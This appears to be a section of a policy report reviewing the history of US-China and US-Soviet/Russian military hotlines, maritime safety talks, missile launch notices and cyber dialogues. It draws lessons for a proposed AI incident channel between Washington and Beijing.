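The *defence telephone link* between the two defence ministries took much longer to set up. The Pentagon formally proposed it in February 2004, China agreed in principle in November 2007, and the two sides signed in February 2008. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* explains that one side requests a call, the other has 48 hours or more to respond, and then senior officials talk over an encrypted line. They can talk immediately if both want to, but neither has to, so in practice the link is more a way to schedule calls than an instant hotline.

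The first operational use of the US-China military hotline, in May 2008, went well. An American admiral called a Chinese general about two cargo planes bringing earthquake relief supplies to Sichuan.

### Belgrade and the spy plane

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The Americans had mistaken the building for a military supply office. President Clinton apologised and tried to phone Jiang Zemin, China's leader, but Jiang didn't speak to him until 14 May.

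China suspended contacts between the two militaries, broke off talks on arms control and human rights, and kept American warships out of Hong Kong until September. The suspension was not quite complete: according to Kan's chronology, a Chinese delegation that included military officers visited Edwards Air Force Base in California on 18 May to discuss air traffic control. In July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries. Formal defence talks resumed the following January, after about eight months.

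On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where authorities held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Prueher was by then ambassador in Beijing and had the telephone numbers he needed. But the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer him, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). Green says President Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang and failed. The crew went home after Prueher delivered a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

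This time, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld allowed military contacts only case by case after the collision, and the main defence talks did not resume until late 2002. The maritime talks resumed sooner. Officers held a special meeting on Guam in September 2001 to discuss the collision, and the third annual meeting followed in April 2002. An American statement distributed by the Office of International Information Programs (2002) described the April meeting as "professional and cooperative".

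This is some evidence that narrow, practical talks recover faster than broad ones. But the "annual" meetings were already behind schedule, since the third took place more than four years after the agreement. The two sides needed eight years to arrange their first joint search-and-rescue exercise. They held no maritime meetings in 2007, although that year had no crisis comparable to Belgrade or Hainan. When the talks resumed in February 2008, the Chinese side wanted to use them to argue about policy, and the Americans opposed this.

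### Calls about holidays and calls about ships

In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. When the Americans phoned, "No one answered. It just rang," recalls Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy. It took about 24 hours for the two militaries to talk.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that he hadn't used the defence telephone link, so Gunness may have been describing a call on another line. Paul Haenle, who was working on China at the White House at the time, gives a more favourable account in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (2021), saying that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped to resolve the incident. Both accounts could be right, because a day's delay might be tolerable when unarmed ships are blocking each other but much too long if someone has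 started shooting.

David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. But when the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, and "nothing would happen".

The clearest success came in autumn 2020, when China's military feared that President Trump might start a confrontation before the American election. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, used the defence link to assure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to unofficial dialogues, whose participants had told the Pentagon how worried the Chinese were. Without those dialogues, Milley might not have known what his call needed to address.

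### From Pelosi's visit to the balloon

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. Two days after she left, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures against the United States.

It *cancelled* three sets of military talks:

- talks between theatre commanders, the officers who would direct forces in a war
- the annual defence policy talks
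- meetings under the maritime agreement

It *suspended* five kinds of civilian cooperation:

- talks on climate change
- work against illegal drugs
- the return of illegal immigrants
- legal assistance in criminal cases
- work against cross-border crime

Whether China had "cancelled" or "suspended" a channel was a poor guide to how soon it would return. The suspended climate talks resumed after three months, when Biden and Xi met in Bali. Official work against drugs, also suspended, resumed only in January 2024, the same month as the cancelled defence policy talks. The other two cancelled channels returned later that year. Meetings under the maritime agreement resumed in April, after a 20-month gap, and the theatre commanders talked by video in September.

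The defence telephone link wasn't on either list, but neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor Milley could reach his Chinese counterpart during the crisis. A channel can evidently go unanswered even while it formally remains open.

Relations were improving when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February 2023, and within hours the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Wei refused, and his ministry later said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The Americans also used contact as a signal, by calling off Secretary of State Blinken's planned trip to Beijing. After Austin and Wei met in November 2022, the two countries' defence ministers didn't speak again until April 2024, almost 17 months later.

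At their meeting in Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts and to hold talks on AI. Their officials also held a round of nuclear arms control talks that month. China halted the arms control talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and the talks had not resumed when Biden left office six months later.

But China kept the maritime talks going in 2024, and in November it accepted the statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It seems to have chosen to stop the arms control talks because it didn't much value them. Freeman and McFarland cite Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who argues that Beijing puts secrecy and the growth of its retaliatory force ahead of reassuring Washington. With those priorities, Beijing would have little reason to miss the talks.

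### The maritime talks in 2025 and 2026

The maritime meetings have taken place twice a year since April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The April 2025 session was the first working-level military meeting of Trump's second term.

The two governments describe these meetings differently, and each can apparently tell its own public that it attended to complain about the other. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) presented the April session as an effort to reduce unsafe behaviour by Chinese ships and aircraft. Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says* reported that China's navy publicly criticised American patrols through waters that China claims after the November session in Hawaii. Jiang (2026), in *China, US militaries highlight value of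 good communication*, reported that the navy repeated the complaint after another Hawaii meeting in May 2026.

The next session opened in Shanghai on 18 November 2026, two days after Washington tightened its chip rules, and ran through the day of the Shenzhen summit. The short statement in China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) omits the usual criticism of American patrols. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed on topics for 2027. The session suggests that officers can keep meeting during a technology dispute, although few Chinese officials would have wanted to cancel a meeting on the day Xi was hosting Trump.

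The two militaries are also trying again to improve crisis communication, and a working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. China's defence ministry counts this as the group's fourth meeting, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). But Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* calls it the first meeting of a group that grew out of the September summit. The Chinese count is more likely to be right, since the two sides set up a working group on crisis communications in 2020. The Pentagon said the officers had discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, but gave no details.

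### Three exchanges with technical work

Hotlines and naval meetings require little sharing of technology. Three other US-China exchanges were closer to what joint work on AI safety might involve, and none survived intact.

From 1994, scientists at America's three nuclear weapons laboratories worked with their counterparts at the academy that designs China's warheads. They concentrated on problems such as verifying a nuclear test ban and keeping track of nuclear material, and avoided weapons design. In July 1998 they demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding stored nuclear material and detecting its removal. That September the Pentagon agreed to let a Chinese delegation visit a monitoring centre at Sandia, one of the three laboratories.

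The exchanges stopped in 1999 amid a spying scandal in Washington, and it hardly mattered whether the safety work itself had leaked anything. In April the director of central intelligence confirmed that China had obtained classified information about American nuclear weapons through espionage. Kan notes that China had also learned from published sources, and that it was uncertain whether China had acquired any blueprints. A congressional committee released a report on Chinese espionage in May, less than three weeks after the Belgrade bombing.

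Civilian agencies from the two countries later resumed some of the work on protecting nuclear material and opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016. The weapons laboratories never restored their original programme. Cooperation therefore returned in areas where it was useful and did not bring warhead designers together.

The track 1.5 nuclear dialogue that NTI describes lasted longer, from 2004 to 2019. It continued even while China had suspended official military contacts, including after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. The Trump administration ended it by withdrawing the funding. American officials had wanted official nuclear talks for years, but according to Kan, China failed to follow up on a 2006 agreement to discuss the subject. The people paying for an unofficial substitute may have lost patience. In March 2024, American and Chinese experts held an unofficial meeting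 on nuclear weapons in Shanghai, the first in five years.

The 2015 cyber agreement is easier to test because it promised a change in behaviour. That September, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. They also set up a twice-yearly dialogue on cybercrime, and a hotline followed in 2016.

Intrusions did fall. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, and saw active break-ins drop from more than 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and China had responded by leaving a joint working group on cybersecurity, so the decline began while the official cyber talks were suspended.

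Several things could explain the fall. The charges may have embarrassed Beijing, and Washington was threatening sanctions shortly before the 2015 summit. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who did private work. FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed, and some hackers may have become harder to detect. The agreement may have helped keep the numbers low for a year or two, but it probably didn't cause most of the fall.

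In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was well outside the terms of the agreement, although he thought there was still much less hacking than before 2015. The cybercrime dialogue had met three times by the end of 2016. The first Trump administration replaced it with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once, in October 2017.

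### Why don't Chinese officials answer?

Many American officials believe that China treats talks as a reward. Ely Ratner, an assistant secretary of defense under Biden, told senators after the balloon incident that Beijing opened and closed channels to show whether it was pleased with the United States. China's refusal to talk without "the proper atmosphere" fits this reading. So do its suspensions of military exchanges over Taiwan arms sales, since cancelling a general's visit does not make an arms sale less dangerous. Kan writes that some Americans worry their government gives China leverage by valuing the contacts so highly.

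The second reading is that China sees hotlines as encouraging risky American behaviour. Freeman and McFarland call this "seatbelts for speeders", because a driver who feels protected may drive faster. Chinese officials want American ships and spy planes to stay further from their coast. If a phone call could make every close encounter safe, the Americans would have less reason to leave. "They want us to be anxious and nervous," Green says. In 2021, a Chinese defence spokesman similarly said that Washington shouldn't ask for a hotline while increasing its forces in the region.

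If China treats talks as a reward, we would expect it to refuse calls whenever relations are bad, whatever the subject. If it sees hotlines as a licence for American military activity near China, we would expect it to refuse mainly calls about that activity, and it would have less reason to avoid other subjects.

The record doesn't fit either explanation perfectly. The balloon call concerned a Chinese object over the United States, so China's refusal to take it looks more like a withheld reward. Yet relations were also terrible in 2020, after Washington closed China's consulate in Houston, and Milley still got through. Beijing badly wanted to know whether an attack was coming, and Milley offered an answer.

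Some of the silence may have less to do with strategy than with constraints on Chinese officials. A Chinese officer can't improvise with a foreign general, and Freeman and McFarland say nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days. Officials who talk anyway risk accusations of foreign influence. Victor Cha of CSIS adds that nobody wants to take bad news to the leadership. These constraints explain a delay of 12 or 24 hours fairly well, but they can't explain a gap of almost 17 months between ministerial conversations.

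Chinese experts also disagree with one another. Of several Haenle spoke to in 2021, some wanted more military contact to reduce suspicion, while others thought that less certainty about China's intentions would help deter the United States. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, argues that the weaker military power can't safely be as open as the stronger one.

An AI incident channel could run into most of these problems. According to Fortune, Chinese leaders suspect that Americans use hotlines to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. In the Chengdu hospital example, a message saying that the American agent had got in by accident would fit that suspicion. The 2020 call suggests that Beijing is more likely to listen if the message contains information it needs, such as how to remove the agent.

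The channel's format could also help. Freeman and McFarland like Ruhl's idea of a text-only line on which a junior official can acknowledge a message without replying to it. That would suit a system in which only the leadership can decide what to say, but it wouldn't help if the leadership had decided to say nothing.

### What keeps a channel alive

Godek and Elmgren based their proposed AI dialogue partly on the maritime agreement. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks about shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in talking. The table shows whether the main cases met the first two conditions.

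| Channel and starting year | Regular meetings? | Narrow scope? | What interrupted it | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime talks, 1998 | Yes, with gaps | Yes | China cancelled them in August 2022 | Meetings resumed in April 2024 |
| Leaders' hotline, 1998 | No | No | Jiang didn't take calls in 1999 and 2001 | In 1999 the leaders spoke after a week |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | No | Yes | China refused a call in February 2023 | Ministers spoke again in April 2024 |
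| Official arms control talks, 2023 | No, only one round | No | China halted them in July 2024 | Nothing before January 2025 |
| Laboratory exchanges, 1994 | Yes | Yes | American spying scandal in 1999 | Only civilian nuclear security work |
| Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Washington withdrew funding in 2019 | An unofficial meeting in March 2024 |
| Cybercrime dialogue, 2015 | Yes, until 2017 | Yes | Washington replaced it with a broader dialogue | One round of the replacement |

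Regular meetings and a narrow scope aren't enough to keep a channel open. The laboratory exchanges, the track 1.5 dialogue and the cybercrime dialogue had both, and all three ended. China didn't end any of them by cancelling meetings. The first two ended because of decisions or events in Washington, so a dialogue designed only to withstand Chinese anger could still fail.

Mutual benefit looks more important, but the argument is circular if the only evidence that talks were useful is that they survived. There is some separate evidence for the maritime talks. American and Chinese ships and aircraft meet constantly, so officers always have recent incidents to discuss, and each government gets a chance to object to the other's conduct. The Americans came to doubt the value of the laboratory exchanges once they believed China was stealing nuclear secrets. The cyber agreement was partly a way for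 China to avoid sanctions, a benefit that faded once the threat had passed.

Godek and Elmgren's conditions also omit the leaders' permission. Even the maritime talks stopped for 20 months when China's leaders were angry, and they resumed only after Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts. The Chinese military still describes the meetings as a way to carry out what the two presidents have agreed.

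A regular format may make it easier to restart talks. The first maritime session after the break took place less than five months after the Woodside summit, and nobody had to negotiate a new agreement first. By contrast, the defence telephone link took four years from American proposal to signature. This fits Godek and Elmgren's argument, if "sustain" means that talks recover from a shock rather than avoid one.

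The maritime talks have done less for safety. They didn't prevent the 2001 collision or the harassment of the *Impeccable*. At a session in Honolulu in October 2010, the Chinese officers rejected the possibility of an accident because, in their view, any new collision would be America's fault. Kan suggests that such encounters may come from conflicting interests, not misunderstandings. If China means to push American ships away, explaining what its captains are doing won't make them stop.

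The meetings became more useful after 2014, when the two governments agreed on written rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Officers can now go through those rules each year and ask whether a particular pilot came too close. The AI dialogue has no such text yet. Even a one-page procedure for reporting incidents would let its members check at the next meeting whether both sides had followed it, including whether they had answered each other's calls.

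## Which US-Soviet and US-Russian arrangements outlasted the tension around them?

From 1972 the American and Soviet navies had a written list of things their crews must not do to each other, which the US-China maritime talks lacked for their first 16 years. The two navies kept meeting to discuss the list after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and American and Russian officers were still doing so in 2021. The hotline between Washington and Moscow and an agreement to announce missile launches have also lasted. Only part of a set of cyber measures from 2013 survived a later crisis.

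### Rules for ships that followed each other

In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into an ocean-going one, and its ships and aircraft began to shadow the Americans. In 1967 American and Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The damage was minor, but Gerald Ford, then House Republican leader, suggested that American captains be allowed to use their weapons in such cases. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, quotes the Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, replying that it was "not hard to imagine" what would happen if colliding warships started shooting. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes of an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew.

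Washington had proposed talks that March, but Moscow didn't accept until November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. Gorshkov and the US navy secretary, John Warner, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

The agreement lets ships spy on each other but limits how they do it. A Soviet ship may follow an American carrier that is launching aircraft, but it must stay clear and not get in the way of the launch. It also can't pretend to attack, fire objects towards passing ships or shine a searchlight at the carrier's bridge, which could dazzle the officers steering. Pilots can't practise attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop dangerous objects near them.

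The agreement requires captains to avoid the risk of collision but sets no minimum distance, which leaves room for argument. However, its list of forbidden acts is specific enough for a crew to know when the other side has committed one.

Under the supporting procedures described by the Federation of American Scientists, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as live firing. The two sides report incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review what happened. The first review, in Washington in May 1973, produced a protocol in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships.

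### The review after Afghanistan

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, five months before the next review of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement (IncSea) was due in Moscow. In April 1980 the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the agreement's rules around the *Harlan County*, a landing ship sent to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the Soviets might then claim the Americans had breached the agreement, and that the review was the place to complain about violations.

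Cifrino won, and the Americans went to Moscow. They refused lavish entertainment outside the capital to show their disapproval of the invasion. The Soviet officers were offended and kept saying that their navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan. For the next few years the hosts kept things plain, a style that Winkler calls "saltines and seltzer". In 1979 the visiting Soviet officers had toured New York and Newport, but in 1981 they went to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia.

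Cutting the social programme let the Americans show that relations weren't normal without giving up the meeting, and the programme was easy to restore later. Cifrino's argument also explains why bad behaviour at sea didn't end the reviews, since the Americans needed the meeting more when they had more to complain about.

The reviews could also help with disputes that arose from government orders rather than officers' own decisions. In February 1988, two American warships sailed through Soviet waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and two Soviet warships deliberately bumped into them. Both sides were following orders from the highest levels of government. Griffiths writes that admirals discussed the episode at their annual meeting four months later and made recommendations to their governments, which settled the legal dispute the following year.

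The record after the Soviet Union's collapse is less complete. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) say in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that the meetings have taken place every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014. The 2014 gap coincided with Russia's annexation of Crimea, but no comparable crisis explains the other two. In 2016 the Americans used the meeting to object to Russian aircraft and ships passing dangerously close to theirs. The meetings attract so little attention that sources disagree about where that one was held. It was in Moscow according to the U.S. Navy's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, but in Naples according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016).

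*U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea* (Mccurdy, 2021) reported on a review in Moscow in May 2021. It's harder to confirm that the navies have met since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Alberque and colleagues treat the agreement as still in force, but it can remain so without the meetings that made it useful.

### Did the agreement make the sea safer?

Incidents are usually said to have fallen from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) takes this figure from another author and doesn't explain what counted as an incident. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a description of Winkler's book, mentions about 250 hostile encounters over the whole period before the agreement. At 100 a year, the two navies would have passed that total in less than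 three years. The two counts must use different definitions, so the exact size of the fall doesn't deserve much weight.

Incidents probably fell, since the American navy secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that they were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But the agreement may not have caused all of the fall. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) reports that incidents had already dropped sharply from late 1968 until the end of 1969, when there was no agreement, partly because the Americans had complained. They rose again in 1970 after a Soviet exercise with more than 200 ships. A comparison that starts in a year with many incidents can therefore overstate the agreement's effect.

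The two governments' reasons for signing could also have made their crews more careful. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation mattered most. Relations were also improving, and each side now had spy ships and aircraft that the other could harass. A Soviet interpreter said privately that his navy's leaders worried about inexperienced captains. Those leaders might have told their captains to keep their distance even without a treaty.

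The best evidence that the agreement itself helped is Lehman's 1983 account of changes that followed particular complaints. He said that when a certain kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman was praising his own navy's work, so he wasn't a neutral witness, but changes tied to particular complaints are much more convincing evidence than a general decline.

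During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo gives the agreement some credit for the lack of serious incidents, though both governments also had strong reasons not to start a war that month. Near the end of the crisis, Soviet ships reportedly practised attacks on the American carriers, even though the rules forbade it. The agreement may have prevented accidents without making either navy less threatening. Zhang, in *Beyond Competition*, goes further, arguing that it "merely changed the form of confrontation". Even then, the agreement would have been worthwhile if the new form killed fewer people.

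### A hotline without a telephone

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took about 12 hours to receive, decode and translate a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963.

The Washington-Moscow hotline consisted of teleprinters, machines that typed out messages sent over a wire. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and each side translated what it received. Both sides encrypted their messages with tapes that they destroyed afterward. Writing gave leaders time to think and meant that nobody had to interpret an angry voice.

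Operators tested the Washington-Moscow hotline every hour. They sent literary passages and other harmless texts, because a test message that looked political could have caused the alarm the hotline was meant to prevent. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so military technicians and translators kept the line working, and the presidents rarely used it.

The first known use of the Moscow-Washington hotline in a crisis came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote first, and he and President Johnson exchanged about 20 messages over six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier towards it and told Kosygin they were going to investigate, because Soviet officers could see the planes taking off and might otherwise have thought the United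 States was joining the war.

That message is the closest precedent for an AI incident warning. It concerned something the other side could see and might misunderstand, and it arrived in time to help. But two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop advancing into Syria. Johnson answered and moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting stopped that day, but Israel had by then taken the territory it wanted, so it's hard to know how much the messages achieved.

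The hotline between Washington and Moscow has outlasted the Soviet Union. The two governments modernised it in 1971, 1984 and 1988, and added satellite links. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that a secure line between the presidents still existed but that they weren't using it.

### Announcing missile launches

A test missile can look like the start of a nuclear attack until its path becomes clear. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to announce launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. On 31 May 1988 they extended the promise to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must give the planned date, launch area and expected impact area at least 24 hours ahead. It is valid for four days, so a delay for bad weather doesn't require a new one.

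The notices travel between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in Washington and one in Moscow, with translators and experts on duty. The centers handle notices under several agreements, so their staff are used to exchanging messages.

How the negotiators reached this agreement helps explain why it survived. In the early 1980s Moscow refused to discuss such measures apart from a full arms treaty, and there was no progress. In May 1988 the two sides separated launch notices from the negotiations on a treaty to cut strategic weapons and finished an agreement on them within weeks. The treaty took another three years. It also required each side to share flight data from its missile tests, but Alberque and colleagues note that those provisions lapsed in December 2009. The launch notices, which had their own legal basis, continued.

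A harder test of the 1988 agreement, under which the United States and Russia notify each other of ballistic missile launches, came in February 2023, when Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons. Moscow said it would keep sending launch notices, and in June 2023 the State Department said the United States would too. That October Russia's foreign ministry said it was still doing so. In April 2025 the State Department confirmed that the agreement remained in force independently of New START.

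Russia also warned Washington before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. According to the Kremlin, the warning went out automatically about 30 minutes before the launch. The 1988 agreement requires 24 hours' notice, but it doesn't cover intermediate-range missiles like the Oreshnik. Even while attacking a country that the United States was arming, Russia wanted American officers to know that the missile wasn't aimed at them.

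New START expired on 5 February 2026. That May, Alberque and colleagues wrote that they believed both countries were still exchanging launch notices, because neither had accused the other of stopping. The inference is reasonable, since each side's satellites can detect the other's missile launches and it would know if a notice was missing. But the notices are confidential, and a lack of accusations is weaker evidence than a published record would be.

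Even a properly sent notice can fail if it doesn't reach the right people in the government that receives it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the warning hadn't reached the radar crews. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way if the duty officer receives a message but the people defending the affected network never see it.

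### What unofficial scientists could show

Scientists from the two blocs also met at the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 with a meeting of 22 scientists in Canada. The Dartmouth Conferences brought together prominent Americans and Soviets from 1960. Both series continued through several crises. Pugwash participants helped spread the idea that missile defences could speed up an arms race, and the two governments accepted that idea in a 1972 treaty. Researchers who study track two dialogues find this kind of influence hard to prove, for reasons that also apply to AI dialogues.

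A later project produced measurements as well as conversations. President Reagan's administration argued that nobody could reliably check a nuclear test ban because the Soviets might hide small underground explosions. In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers, which record ground movement, near each country's main test site.

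By July American scientists had instruments running at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. They added two more stations, at Bayanaul and Karasu, and later put some instruments in boreholes to reduce noise from wind and traffic. The Soviet Union had paused testing, so the team recorded earthquakes and background vibrations. In September 1987 Soviet workers set off conventional explosives, of 10 to 20 tonnes each, so that the scientists could compare the signals with blasts of known size.

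The stations showed that the ground was quiet and that the local rock carried high-frequency vibrations well. Monitors inside the country could therefore detect much smaller explosions than distant monitors could. The data also helped with a dispute over whether Soviet tests had exceeded an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. Vibrations fade faster in the rock under Nevada, so an analyst who assumed the same of Kazakhstan would overestimate the size of a Soviet explosion.

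This didn't solve the whole problem of verification. A country could still try to muffle a very small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The scientists had shown what such a network could detect, but the Soviet authorities still controlled when it recorded. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, they had the American instruments switched off during the explosions.

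In 1988 the US and Soviet governments ran a joint experiment in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they agreed on detailed checks for the 150-kiloton limit. The NRDC project had made it harder to claim that Moscow would never admit foreign monitors. It probably helped bring about the agreement, but official negotiators had begun separate talks in 1987, and the Americans preferred a different measuring technique. The United States also kept testing until 1992.

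### The cyber measures that Crimea interrupted

In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin announced three ways to avoid misunderstandings over cyberattacks. The countries' computer emergency teams would share technical information about malicious software. Officials could send urgent questions about an attack through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The White House cybersecurity coordinator would have a direct line to a senior official on Russia's Security Council. The presidents also set up a working group to meet regularly on wider threats.

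The group had barely started when Russia seized Crimea. In the spring of 2014, Washington suspended the presidential commission that the group belonged to, and the regular meetings stopped, but the communication link remained. On 31 October 2016, a week before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow about interference in the vote. Moscow's reply was reportedly noncommittal.

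The result was mixed by the report's three standards. The dialogue didn't last. The channel worked in the sense that one side sent a message and the other answered, but there is no good evidence that the message changed Russian behaviour. The message was also an accusation about a deliberate operation, whereas the link was better suited to asking about an attack whose origin was unclear.

The two governments tried again in 2021, with expert talks about ransomware gangs. Russian police arrested members of one gang in January 2022. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month, and in April a Russian official said that Washington had ended the talks. They ended even though their subject was narrow and they had arguably just produced a result.

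### What the survivors have in common

The table compares the three long-lived arrangements with three that failed. The Joint Data Exchange Center was an early-warning office that American and Russian officers were going to run together in Moscow. The Cooperative Airspace Initiative let NATO and Russian controllers share radar data on aircraft that might have been hijacked.

| Arrangement | Who ran it | Routine use | What each side had to provide | What happened |
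|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Military technicians and translators | Hourly tests | A reply | Still existed in 2024 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Naval officers | Yearly reviews | Compliance that the other navy could see | In force, with a review in 2021 |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Staff of the risk reduction centres | Before launches | A date and two locations | Apparently still working in May 2026 |
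| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | Officers from both countries, as planned | None | Early-warning data, staff and money | Never opened |
| Cooperative Airspace Initiative, working from 2011 | Controllers and military officers | Yearly exercises | Radar data | NATO and Russia abandoned it in 2014 |
| Cyber working group, 2013 | Diplomats and security officials | Barely began | Willingness to meet | Washington suspended it in 2014 |

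Having operators in charge helped the naval agreement. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) contrasts the officers who managed it, some of whom might one day have to enforce it at sea, with career diplomats. The officers also shared a professional culture. But operators ran the airspace project too, and politicians abandoned it after it had completed three exercises.

*Routine use* kept people in practice and made contact less politically significant, since sending a test message doesn't signal friendship. But the airspace project also had a routine, so routine use wasn't enough to make an arrangement last either.

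*Low publicity* is a less exact description, because the naval agreement was signed very publicly during Nixon's visit to Moscow and the hotline is famous. But the daily work drew little attention, so the officers at the 1980 review didn't have to explain to television viewers why they were meeting the Soviets.

The clearest difference is that the arrangements that lasted didn't depend on trust. A captain can see whether a ship has crossed his bow, and a satellite can detect an unannounced missile. The joint centre required Washington and Moscow to share early-warning data while they were arguing about missile defence, and they also disagreed over money, legal liability and taxes. They never managed to open it, but they kept exchanging launch notices.

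Disputes can interrupt even simple notices. Russia began announcing its missile launches in 2004 under the Hague Code of Conduct, an international arrangement with more than 140 members, but stopped in 2008, partly because the United States wasn't doing the same. The United States started in 2010. Launch notices under the bilateral agreement continued throughout.

### The failures that nobody wrote down

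Historical comparisons like these are biased toward arrangements that lasted. The naval agreement has a published text, official statements and anniversaries, and at least one historian has studied it for decades. Talks that failed in their first month may have left almost no record.

Looking only at the channels that survived could greatly distort the conclusions. Suppose rivals set up 20 channels, and operators ran 4 of the 5 that survived and 12 of the 15 that failed. Operators would have run 80 percent of each group, so their involvement would not explain why some channels survived. Someone who studied only the 5 survivors could wrongly conclude that it did.

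Some failed efforts are easy to find because they produced a signed document, as the joint centre did, but others left almost no record. In April 2008 President Bush told Putin that he worried about a missile test causing a nuclear war by mistake, and both men were optimistic about reaching an understanding. Alberque and colleagues found this in a memorandum of the conversation, but they found no sign that anything came of it. Without the memorandum, historians might not know about the attempt.

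The US agreement's success also led other NATO members to copy it. European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve members, including the United States, that signed such naval agreements with Moscow. Those agreements would allow a better comparison because the rules were similar but the countries differed. It would be useful to know how many of the twelve kept holding reviews after 2014, and whether their ships had fewer incidents than before.

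### Why AI is a harder case

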